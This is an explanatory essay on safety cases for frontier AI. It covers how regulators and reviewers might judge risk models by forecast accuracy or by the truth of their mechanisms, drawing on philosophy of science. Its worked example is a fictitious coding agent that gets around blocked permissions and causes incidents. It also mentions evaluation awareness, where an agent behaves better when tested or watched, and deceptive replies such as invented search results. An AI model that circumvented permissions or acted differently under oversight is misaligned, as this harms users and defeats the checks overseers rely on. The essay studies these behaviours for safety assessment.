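# Instrumentalist and realist standards for judging risk models in AI safety cases

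## What a safety case claims and two ways to judge it

A safety case is a document in which the developer or operator of a system argues from evidence that people can use it safely enough for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways in Britain have written safety cases for decades, mostly to satisfy a regulator before they build or run something dangerous. Since 2024, researchers and companies have tried to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

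Every safety case needs a risk model, which sets out how harm could come about and how likely it is. Reviewers can judge a risk model by whether it correctly forecasts the incident rate when the system goes into new use, or by whether its explanation of the harm is true. The incident rate is the number of defined harmful or unwanted events per unit of use, such as per 100,000 sessions. A risk model can do well on one test and badly on the other, so a regulator deciding whether to approve a deployment needs to know which test counts.

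### From reactor licences to AI companies

The safety case began in British nuclear regulation. A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to a 1959 Act, revised in 1965, that introduced a licensing scheme and with it the duty to produce a safety case, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six industries. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* sets out who may hold a site licence, while the duty to write a safety case is now in the licence conditions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains to its inspectors that condition 23 requires a licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

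Other industries followed, usually after fatal accidents. The 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Railways came under a similar rule in 1994, after a fire at King's Cross station, a derailment at Clapham and the start of privatisation. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its procurement standard in 1996. The latest addition is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*).

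Safety cases make the operator do more of the explaining. Under the older approach, the regulator wrote technical rules and the operator showed that it had followed them. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses means that suit the plant and must argue that they meet the goal. This approach is attractive where technology changes faster than rules can, which is much of the reason AI researchers took an interest in it.

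Safety cases have also failed, and one failure bears directly on risk models. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the safety case left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where fuel and heat came together. Design changes from the 1960s onwards had created the danger. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm and had come to seem normal. That experience misled people about a danger that a correct account of the aircraft's pipework would have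 exposed.

It is hard to say whether safety cases make industries safer, because nobody has measured their effect. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them, and they point out that regulators certify airliners, which have very few accidents, without requiring a safety case. Industries adopted the method because writing safety reasoning down seems obviously better than leaving it implicit, and that is a decent reason.

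The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) set out how a developer might argue that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposed how companies and governments could use them. The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, started a programme of "sketches", which are partial safety cases for systems more advanced than any that then existed. It noted that two developers had already included something similar in their policies. Anthropic wrote of "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind of a safety case with "red team validation" (a red team is a group whose job is to break the safeguards). Between December 2024 and June 2025, AISI published four such sketches and templates, along with a general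 explanation, in its *Safety Cases* series.

Companies' use of safety cases is still new. In September 2026, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quoted OpenAI calling them an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the company's new processes.

### The parts, and where the risk model sits

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objective, scope, evidence and argument. They illustrate these parts by sketching a safety case for an imaginary language model that anyone with a free account can use.

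The objective is the level of safety that the developer claims. In the sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million. The scope specifies which model the claim covers, with which safeguards, who has access to it, and for how long. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and for some further training. Once changes exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside red teams, consultations with experts and extrapolations of how capable the system may become. The argument connects the evidence to the objective through a hierarchy of claims. Reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer must use the argument to persuade them otherwise.

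The risk model is part of the argument. It contains mechanism claims, which are statements about what in the system, its safeguards or its surroundings causes or prevents harm, and an estimate of how likely harm is, to compare with the objective. Safety engineers build the model before they write the argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), they usually identify hazards (potential sources of harm), then estimate the risk from each as a combination of probability and severity, reduce it where they can, and carry the remaining risk into the safety argument.

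Clymer and colleagues adapt that order for AI. The developer first turns the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" into claims about specific outcomes, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers. The developer then divides the whole deployed system, which may include millions of running copies of the model along with monitoring software and human staff, into smaller subsystems. Next, the developer estimates the chance that each subsystem could cause one of those outcomes alone, and then considers what the subsystems could do in combination. The developer can also combine the probabilities for the individual claims into one overall figure, which must be below a threshold such as 0.1% for the period of deployment.

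That last step is rare. Feakins and colleagues observe that the great majority of published safety-case analyses for frontier AI are qualitative. This limits how anyone can judge them, because incident counts can support or undermine a numerical estimate but can hardly test the word "unlikely". Even a number can't always be tested this way. A yearly probability of one in ten million means one expected event in ten million years, which is longer than any regulator can wait.

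Clymer and colleagues also supplied the usual way of sorting the arguments themselves:

- Inability: the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- Control: the safeguards around the system prevent the harm, even if the system or its users try to cause it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.

For systems too complex for people to assess, they add deference, in which AI advisers that have earned trust vouch for the safety of other systems. They expected developers to move down the list as systems grew more powerful. OpenAI's November 2026 account roughly fits that order, since it relies on containment and monitoring during training and puts more weight on alignment once a model is in wider use.

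Each type of argument contains claims about how things work and claims about what will happen. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops an inability argument for cyberattacks, and Clymer and colleagues describe the general pattern for such arguments. A red team lists the ways someone could use the system to do harm and designs simpler tasks that the system would have to be able to do before it could cause those harms. Developers then train the system on those tasks. If it still fails, they conclude that it cannot cause those harms. This conclusion also assumes that the extra training brings out whatever ability the system has, which is a claim about mechanism, and that the system will keep failing throughout the deployment, which is a forecast.

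Trustworthiness arguments depend even more on test results holding in actual use. Their weak point is distribution shift, a change in users, tasks, tools or permissions between the developer's tests and deployment. For example, Clymer and colleagues point out that the public may collectively put far more effort into tricking a system than its evaluators did.

### Two standards

The names for the two ways of judging a risk model come from the philosophy of science, where instrumentalists value a theory for its predictions and realists want to know whether it is true. Developers, regulators and authors do not describe themselves in these terms, so applying either label to them is an interpretation of what they do.

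Under the instrumentalist standard, a risk model is acceptable if its forecasts of incident rates on new deployments prove accurate enough. Under the realist standard, it is acceptable only if there is good evidence that its mechanism claims are at least approximately true. Applying these standards requires two more terms. Calibration is agreement between forecast rates and the rates later observed. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in a safety case.

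| | Instrumentalist standard | Realist standard |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer submits | Forecasts with a date and a range, made before the deployment starts, of how often defined incidents will occur, plus the results of earlier forecasts | The mechanism claims on which the risk estimate depends, with experiments, incident investigations or other evidence for each, and the rival explanations |
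| What counts as passing | Calibration within a margin that the parties set beforehand, over enough use to make luck an unlikely explanation | Good evidence for every mechanism claim that matters to the conclusion, and an answer to each serious defeater |
| What counts as refutation | Observed rates outside the margin, by more than chance would explain | A defeater that survives scrutiny, such as incidents that continue at the same rate after the supposed cause has gone |

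The first standard states an "if" condition and the second an "only if" condition, so a reviewer could in principle apply both by requiring good forecasts as well as well-supported claims about mechanisms. The standards conflict directly when a risk model's forecasts keep coming true but its explanation is unsupported or plainly wrong. An instrumentalist accepts such a model, while a realist does not.

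In the reverse case, the explanation is right but the forecast is wrong. Suppose the developer expected the system to meet twice as many risky situations as before, and it met five times as many. An instrumentalist would rate the model lower. A realist would look for the source of the error, and might keep the claims about the mechanism while correcting the input. That is reasonable, but a developer could use the same reasoning to excuse any missed forecast, so realists need to state in advance which findings would count against a claim.

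Agreement with the existing record also does not satisfy the instrumentalist standard, because anyone can adjust a model until it reproduces known figures. Backtesting, which compares a model's past forecasts with what then happened, is informative only if the forecasters did not know the outcomes.

Older safety writing contains versions of both attitudes. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013), on hospitals, warned that outcome measures can give a false sense of safety to people who do not know whether good results came about "by design or luck". Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI, arguing that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. Both arguments can be read as leaning realist.

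Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, are harder to classify as instrumentalists or realists. They want models that are "valid for the task they are being used for", which an instrumentalist could accept. But they also explain that engineers of critical systems traditionally show that an implementation is safe by understanding how it works in every circumstance, and that this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. If they are right, the realist standard requires an understanding that autopilot engineers can often provide and AI developers mostly cannot, at least in full. Whether AI developers can meet the standard then depends heavily on how much inaccuracy "approximately true" allows.

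Most real cases mix the two. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) calls for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence, and for experiment or analysis that "validates performance assumptions". AISI expects AI developers both to explain why a safety method works and to report that a capable and motivated red team failed to defeat it. The red-team result can be valid without the explanation, though AISI adds that trusting it requires positive reasons to think the search was good.

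### One coding agent, two risk models

In a fictitious example, a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for its users. The agent causes 2 serious incidents per 100,000 sessions, such as deleting a customer's database or copying passwords somewhere public. The safety team has two risk models. In Model A, the incidents happen because the agent misreads instructions. In Model B, they happen because the agent tends to work around blocked permissions. For example, when the system refuses it access to a file, it looks for another way in.

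Both models fit today's record. Suppose that in 100,000 sessions the agent meets 10,000 blocked permissions. Model B then needs a chance of 1 in 5,000 that a block ends in a serious incident:

10,000 × 1/5,000 = 2.

Model A multiplies a different count by a different chance. If 4,000 sessions contain an instruction that is easy to misread, and 1 in 2,000 of those sessions goes badly wrong, the expected number that go badly wrong is again 2.

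A new customer with stricter security wants to use the agent. Its permissions block the agent twice as often, but its instructions are about as clear as other customers'. Model A still forecasts 2 incidents per 100,000 sessions, while Model B forecasts 20,000 × 1/5,000 = 4.

The choice of model also changes what the company should do. If A is right, clearer instructions will lower the rate and stricter permissions will do no harm. If B is right, clearer instructions will achieve little, and a team that responds to each incident by blocking more actions will raise the rate.

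An instrumentalist reviewer records both forecasts and compares them with the incidents that occur, which may take a long time. If incidents occur independently and A is correct, 100,000 sessions will still produce four or more incidents about one time in seven, so four incidents in the first 100,000 would be little help in deciding which model is correct. A million sessions would give much clearer evidence, because the forecasts are then 20 and 40 incidents and chance will rarely produce one count when the other is expected. But the customer will already have experienced those incidents by the time the reviewer can use them to choose between the models.

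A realist reviewer can start testing before the customer signs. The team could block permissions at random in a test environment and see whether incidents follow, or rewrite the ambiguous instructions and see whether incidents stop. The agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The incidents may also have more than one cause. If each explanation accounts for one of today's two incidents, the new deployment should see three, one from misread instructions and two from blocked permissions, a total neither model predicts.

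## Does accurate prediction show that a model is true?

Model B could forecast the new customer's incidents almost perfectly and still be wrong about why they happen. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how much a correct forecast reveals. Scientific realists hold that a theory's continued success at prediction is good reason to think it at least roughly true, including its claims about things nobody can see. Instrumentalists don't draw that conclusion. The dispute was already public in Paris in the 1890s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reports that critics such as Leo Tolstoy expected later generations to discard current theories, as scientists had discarded earlier ones. Nearly all the arguments since then have concerned theories of nature or of markets, and some of them don't apply well to a company's account of its own product.

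### Friedman's falling ball

The best-known argument for judging theories by their predictions comes from the economist Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on method. Critics had complained that real firms don't calculate marginal costs and revenues as textbooks assume. Friedman replied that this didn't matter, so long as firms behave as if they did and the predictions are accurate enough.

One of his examples is a falling body. In a vacuum, a body that starts from rest falls a distance of

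s = ½gt²

in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 32 feet per second per second. A ball that someone drops from a roof very nearly obeys the formula, although the air presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. Is 15 close enough to zero? Friedman thought nobody could answer by looking at the number. It is close enough for a ball and far too much for a feather. The formula also fails for a ball that falls from an aircraft at 30,000 feet, where the air is thinner than at ground level. People find out where the formula works by trying it, and Friedman counted a statement of where it works, and how large its errors are, as part of the hypothesis itself.

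By that rule, a forecast of 2 incidents per 100,000 sessions is incomplete until the developer specifies which customers and permissions it covers and how far off it may be. Friedman also gave two tests for whether an error is too large, which a regulator could adopt almost unchanged. One compares the error with that of the best rival theory, and the other weighs the value of more accuracy against the cost of getting it.

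Friedman's argument is weaker in conditions where nobody has yet tested the theory. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, whose shots an onlooker can predict by supposing that he solves the equations of motion in his head. The player doesn't solve them, but the prediction works because he would not be an expert if he often missed. Similarly, Friedman argued, firms that stray far from maximum returns tend to go out of business. Training selects AI systems in a comparable way, by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well. "The agent acts as if it wanted to finish the task" may therefore predict the agent's behaviour very well. But the equations of motion don't help predict how the player will shoot when drunk, because that depends on how he actually makes his shots. Similarly, how an agent behaves under permissions unlike those in its training depends on what actually produces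 its behaviour, which the "as if" description leaves out.

Musgrave (1981) objected in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption is a claim that some factor's effect is too small to matter. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the reasoning while someone develops the theory.

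The difference matters for safety cases. Suppose a risk model treats incidents in different sessions as independent, as the calculation for Models A and B did. Strictly this is false, because users pass tricks on to one another. The developer might mean any of these:

- Negligibility: users share tricks too rarely to change the yearly count by much.
- Domain: the forecast covers only customers whose users have no contact with one another.
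- Heuristic: the assumption makes a first estimate possible, and a later version will drop it.

Reviewers can check a negligibility assumption against records of how incidents cluster, and a domain assumption against the list of customers. A heuristic assumption, made for convenience, gives them no reason to rely on the risk estimate. Musgrave suspected that theorists under criticism turn a negligibility assumption into a domain assumption and then into a heuristic one without anybody noticing. A developer who did this in a safety case would keep the same estimate while giving up the grounds for it.

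Mäki's *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* adds that whether a factor is negligible also depends on what the forecast is for. Ignoring foreign trade matters less when an economist forecasts inflation for the United States than for Finland, and less still if the central bank needs only a rough forecast. Likewise, shared tricks might barely change the yearly total of incidents but cause most of those on the worst day of the year. Friedman was therefore right that a useful model can contain false sentences, but wrong to conclude that the truth of assumptions doesn't matter, because once the developer explains an assumption's role in the model, it often becomes a claim about the world that reviewers can and should check.

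### Accepting a model without believing it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered constructive empiricism as a more careful alternative to realism in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He agreed with realists that theories are literally true or false, but he held that a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things and events is true. For example, a scientist can use electrons in calculations without deciding whether electrons exist.

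A reviewer who accepts a risk model as empirically adequate believes that it is correct about all observable events, including future ones and ones that nobody recorded. This belief goes well beyond the forecasts that have already come true.

Van Fraassen's distinction between the observable and the unobservable also fits AI poorly. He counted as observable what people can perceive with their unaided senses, and much of Model B is about events of that sort. A reader of the session logs can see that the system refused the agent a file and that the agent then tried another route. A constructive empiricist has to get those claims right, just as a realist does, and can stay neutral only about deeper claims, such as how the agent's neural network represents a refusal. Even there the comparison with electrons is imperfect, because the developer can read every number in the network and the difficulty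 is in working out what the numbers do.

### The miracle argument

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle." If nothing like electrons existed, it would be an astonishing coincidence that so many devices designed around them worked. Somebody defending Model B could similarly argue that if the agent had no tendency to work around blocked permissions, it would be hard to explain why incidents doubled when the blocks doubled.

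Van Fraassen answered that selection explains why current theories predict well. Scientists drop theories that fail, so the theories still in use are the ones that have succeeded so far. Companies can produce the same effect by accident. If 32 analysts guess at random each quarter whether the incident rate will rise or fall, on average one of them will be right every time for five quarters. If a company then uses that analyst's risk model in its safety case, it can show reviewers a perfect record that came from luck.

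The philosopher Colin Howson also objected in 2000 that Putnam's argument ignores base rates. For example, developers might propose 1,000 risk models, of which only 50 are true. If 95% of true models and 20% of false ones pass a forecasting test, then on average 47.5 true models and 190 false ones pass, so only 20% of the models that pass are true. A model that passes is four times as likely to be true as it was before the test, but it is still probably false. If only 1% of false models pass, 83% of the models that pass are true.

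The strength of the miracle argument therefore depends on how demanding the test is. When a new deployment closely resembles the last one, a forecast of "about the same as last quarter" will be very accurate, and nearly every false model will pass. A successful prediction is impressive when simply extending the trend would have given the wrong answer.

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) used historical examples to challenge the argument that a theory's success shows it is true. He listed a dozen theories that had worked well but that scientists now reject, including the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and the theory that light travels through an ether. Geology was also successful between 1920 and 1960, when geologists believed that continents do not move sideways. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose central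 terms refer to real things, there were half a dozen successful theories whose central terms do not.

He also gave cases of unsuccessful theories about things that do exist. In the 18th century, atomic theory explained so little that most chemists abandoned it. A risk model can likewise identify the right cause but forecast badly because it gets the details wrong.

Laudan did not base his ratio of six to one on an actual count, and realists have complained that several of his examples, such as the medical theory of the four humours, never had evidence comparable to that for current science. Later lists by Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, contain harder cases for realists. One is Arnold Sommerfeld's prediction of the fine structure of hydrogen, the small splittings in the lines of light that the gas emits. Sommerfeld derived his formula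 in 1916 by assuming that electrons orbit the nucleus in ellipses, like planets. Physicists later gave up the orbits, added a property called spin that was unknown to Sommerfeld, and arrived at the same formula.

Realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos have responded that a theory's successes support only the parts of the theory that produced them. Kyle Stanford objects that this is too easy in hindsight, because historians use today's theories to decide both which parts were true and which parts produced the successes. Psillos answers that historians can identify the parts responsible from the original derivation, before they ask which parts later theories kept.

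Reviewers of a risk model can follow Psillos's advice without hindsight by removing a claim from the model and checking whether the forecast changes. Model B's calculation uses the number of blocks and the chance that a block ends in a serious incident. It does not use the claim that the agent looks for ways around the block. A correct forecast would therefore support the assumed proportion of blocks that end in serious incidents much more than it would support that explanation.

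### What the record leaves open

Models A and B both fit the existing incident record, so the record does not show which is true. Philosophers call this underdetermination. In the most extreme cases, no possible evidence could show which theory is true. Van Fraassen's example was two versions of Newton's physics that predict the same result for every possible measurement. In one, the solar system is at rest in absolute space, and in the other it moves at a constant velocity.

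Models A and B are easier to separate. Suppose the stricter customer runs a million sessions and has 38 serious incidents, close to Model B's forecast of 40 and far from Model A's 20. If incidents are independent, that count is more probable under Model B by a factor of

(40/20)³⁸ × e^−(40 − 20) ≈ 570.

A third model, Model C, might also explain this result. In Model C, hard tasks cause the serious incidents and also happen to bring the agent up against more blocks. If the stricter customer sets harder work, Model C can also yield a forecast of 40, so the 38 incidents are no reason to prefer B to C. The choice matters in practice, because under Model C the company would gain nothing by loosening permissions. Successful forecasts support a model only against rivals that led to different forecasts, and reviewers may not have thought of all the rivals. Blocking permissions at random would distinguish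 B from C, because hard tasks would then no longer coincide with extra blocks.

Some successes also support a theory more strongly than others. Philosophers distinguish prediction, where the theorist did not yet know the fact, from accommodation, where the theorist already knew it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism as the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. The philosopher John Worrall thinks the strength of support depends on whether the theorist tailored the theory to the fact, not on when the fact became known.

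He uses a case from astronomy. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory required, so John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain its motion. If Newton's theory was right, the motion of Uranus was good evidence for their planet. It could hardly be evidence for the theory as well, since they had chosen the planet's position to make the theory fit. Newton's theory gained support in 1846, when astronomers found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had placed it. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with general relativity, which he had not adjusted to fit it. The anomaly still counted as strong evidence for his theory, even though astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years.

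The same reasoning applies to Models A and B, because the safety team chose the chance in each model so that it would give 2 incidents. The existing record is evidence that if Model B is right, the chance is about 1 in 5,000, but it is no evidence for Model B over Model A.

On Worrall's account, old incident logs can test a model if nobody used them to build it, whereas a rule about dates would exclude them. A regulator will often have trouble establishing that nobody did, because analysts may have seen the old figures and adjusted their assumptions without recording it. A forecast with a date on it is therefore safer evidence, even if Worrall is right in principle. In their introduction to a collection of essays on the subject, Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz report that Samuel Schindler finds two separate accounts of novelty in Worrall's work and accepts neither.

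### Keeping the equations

Worrall also proposed a middle position, structural realism, in 1989, starting from another theory that worked but was wrong. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light reflects at the boundary between two materials, assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic solid ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced the solid with an electromagnetic field but kept Fresnel's equations. Worrall argues, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, that Maxwell's theory preserved more than Fresnel's successful results but less than his full mechanism. Henri Poincaré had drawn a similar lesson in 1900. He thought science can discover how things are related but not what they are in themselves.

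A structural realist could believe that serious incidents rise in proportion to blocked permissions without having a settled view about why. The agent may have learned persistence in training, the error message may read like an invitation to try again, or a software tool may retry automatically. The proportional relationship is enough to forecast incidents for the stricter customer, and it is a stronger claim than a trend line because it identifies what the incidents vary with. But it doesn't help forecast what will happen if the team rewrites the error message.

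The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann noticed a weakness in this kind of position around 1900. If the history of science is a reason to distrust explanations, it is also a reason to distrust equations, unless they survive from one theory to the next. Fresnel's equations did survive, but light has reflected in the same way since the 1820s, whereas the ratio of blocks to incidents could change with the next version of the agent.

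### Belief and licences

Whether a regulator should allow a deployment is a different question from which risk model to believe. Suppose the limit is 5 serious incidents per 100,000 sessions and, for the stricter customer, Model A predicts 2 and Model B predicts 4. The regulator can approve the deployment without knowing which model is true, provided no other serious candidate predicts more than 5. If the limit were 3, the regulator would need to know which model is true, or at least how probable each one is.

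How probable is probable enough? Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the answer depends on the cost of being wrong. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. In its simplest form, let L be the cost of approving an unsafe system, G the cost of refusing a safe one, and p the probability that the system is unsafe. Approval has the lower expected cost when

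p < G / (G + L).

If wrongly approving is 9 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the regulator should approve only when p is below 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, p must be below 1%.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can avoid these judgements by reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to somebody else. In a safety case, the developer would supply p and the regulator would judge how serious a mistake would be. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has decided that the evidence for it is good enough. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found such decisions even earlier in the process. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 for signs that dioxin causes cancer, and counted a different number of tumours each time. They had to classify each borderline slide, and a mistake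 in either direction had consequences for public health or for industry.

Incident counts depend on similar judgements. For example, someone has to decide whether it is a serious incident if the agent copies a password into a log that only three employees can read. A developer that counts only the clearest cases will report a low rate and may appear well calibrated. Regulators therefore have a reason to define serious incidents themselves, whether they apply an instrumentalist or a realist standard.

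Inductive risk gives no general reason to prefer one standard to the other. High stakes call for tighter margins and more sessions under the instrumentalist standard, and for better experiments and fewer unanswered defeaters under the realist one. As Douglas later argued, the harm a mistake could do can affect how much evidence people should demand, but it isn't itself evidence, so the prospect of a terrible disaster is no reason to think Model A false.

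### Risk models for a product

Underdetermination is a smaller problem for AI developers than for most scientists, because developers can copy an agent, change one component and run it again. Astronomers could not do this with Uranus. Developers can also sometimes make a claim about a mechanism true. For example, if a risk model assumes that the agent cannot reach customers' passwords, the developer can remove the passwords from the machine.

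However, the miracle argument is weaker for engineered systems, because designers can usually get the same performance from quite different inner workings, as *Towards a Philosophy of Science of the Artificial*, an essay on realism and engineered systems, points out. The essay uses Herbert Simon's example of a bridge, which behaves as a level surface in normal use. People learn what it is made of when they overload it. Similarly, accurate forecasts of an agent's behavior under ordinary conditions are poor evidence about its inner workings.

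Laudan's individual cases are relevant to AI because they show that a false theory can predict well for decades. But his pessimistic ratio of false to true theories among successful ones can't be applied to AI risk models. He drew it from several centuries of theories about nature, and AI risk models have no comparable history from which to estimate how often successful ones turn out to be false.

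Frequent updates to an AI system are a problem for both realists and instrumentalists. Putnam had in mind theories that repeatedly succeed with things that don't change, such as electrons. When a developer releases a new version every few months, its forecasting record is largely about systems it no longer sells, and its old experiments were all run on those systems. Economists have a similar worry, known as the Lucas critique, that relationships measured under one policy can break down under another. Knowing the mechanism gives reviewers some basis for deciding which parts of the old record still apply. For example, if the incidents came from a tool that retries automatically and the new version uses the same tool, the old figures still provide some evidence.

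None of the classic arguments allows for a subject that notices it is being tested. The search for Neptune did not affect the planet's orbit, but an agent that recognises an evaluation may behave better than usual. It would then be no miracle if a false risk model correctly predicted a low incident count in testing. Worrall's safeguard doesn't help, because the agent may distort the test results even if the analysts built the model without seeing them. Incident counts from ordinary use are less exposed to this problem than staged experiments are, though an agent may also behave differently when it detects monitoring. This point favours the instrumentalist, since realists get much of their evidence from staged experiments.

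## Judging a risk model by its forecasts

A developer that wants reviewers to judge its risk model by results has to commit to numerical forecasts before the results exist. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI reported a trial of this with ChatGPT, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour and more than a million real conversations. Their method can be called instrumentalist because it produces incident rates without any claim about why the incidents happen. That label is an interpretation, since the researchers did not propose the method as a test for safety cases.

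### From definition to score

For the coding agent and its stricter customer, the procedure would go as follows.

1. Define the incident. The developer writes down what counts as serious and how to rule on borderline cases, such as a deleted file that the customer restores from a backup. It also chooses the unit of use. An eight-hour session gives the agent more chances to do damage than a one-minute session, so a rate per session can rise merely because customers set longer tasks.
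2. Freeze the measurement. Nobody can read a million sessions, so the developer gives the job to another AI model, known as a grader, with written instructions. From then on it leaves the grader, the instructions and the sampling method alone.
3. Register the forecast. The developer deposits the expected rate, with a range, somewhere that records the date and keeps the original.
4. Deploy the system and log every change to it. If the company rewrites the agent's instructions in the second week, the forecast no longer concerns quite the same agent.
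5. Measure again in the same way. If the grader overlooks a third of incidents both times, the forecast and the outcome are still comparable, although both are too low.
6. Score the forecast against a baseline, meaning a forecast that anyone could have made without the risk model. The usual baseline is that the rate will stay where it was.

For the stricter customer, Model A can't beat that baseline because both forecast 2 incidents per 100,000 sessions. If the forecast comes true, the developer will have shown that the rate is stable but will have shown nothing about misread instructions.

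The procedure also cannot test every forecast. A developer that sees an alarming forecast may retrain the system or cancel the release, which is sensible, but then nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. The record therefore consists mostly of forecasts that somebody found reassuring.

### Keeping score

Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that get the direction of change right. It is easy to understand, but coin tosses would score about 50%, and a forecast that a rate will rise from 10 to 11 counts as correct even if the rate rises to 100.

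Multiplicative error measures how far a forecast misses by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of half or double the actual rate scores 2. This measure suits misbehaviour because some kinds occur once in 100,000 replies and others several hundred times, so a miss of five incidents is enormous for the rare kinds but trivial for the common ones.

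Neither measure allows for luck. If a developer forecasts one incident and two occur, the multiplicative error is 2, but chance alone often produces that result. Log loss takes chance into account by measuring how improbable the forecast made the actual count. If incidents occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and a forecast of λ incidents gives a count of k the probability

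e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Without the k! term, which is the same for every forecast, it comes to

λ − k ln λ.

Suppose 15 incidents occur in 100,000 sessions, where one developer forecast 20 and another forecast 10. Their losses are

20 − 15 ln 20 ≈ −24.94

10 − 15 ln 10 ≈ −24.54.

A lower log loss is better, so the forecast of 20 scores better by about 0.4 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Both developers missed by five, but counts vary more when the expected number is larger, so 15 is less surprising to somebody who expected 20. The gap is small, because the count was only about 1.5 times as probable under the better forecast. With 150 incidents in a million sessions, the gap would be 4 nats and the count would be more than 50 times as probable.

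Log loss is also attractive to a regulator because forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a rate they don't believe, and because it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. A forecast of 2 incidents when 20 occur scores 28 nats worse than a perfect forecast, while a forecast of 20 when 2 occur scores 13 nats worse.

It takes many forecasts to establish calibration. If the developer gives ranges that should contain the outcome nine times in ten, about 18 of 20 outcomes should fall inside them. Forecasts that repeat last quarter's rate can also pass this test while nothing changes, so the procedure needs a baseline to compare the model's forecasts against.

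### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start from conversations between users and an older model. They pick a user message at random, delete everything after it and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if a user had asked GPT-5.2 for a museum's opening hours, the researchers would delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write one.

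A grader, here GPT-5 Thinking, labels each new reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of replies it flags. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model.

The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. They left out business accounts, API use, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore describe ordinary chat, and some of the riskier uses are missing.

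The team made forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The team registered a single number for each category, without a range, so nobody can check whether the team was appropriately uncertain.

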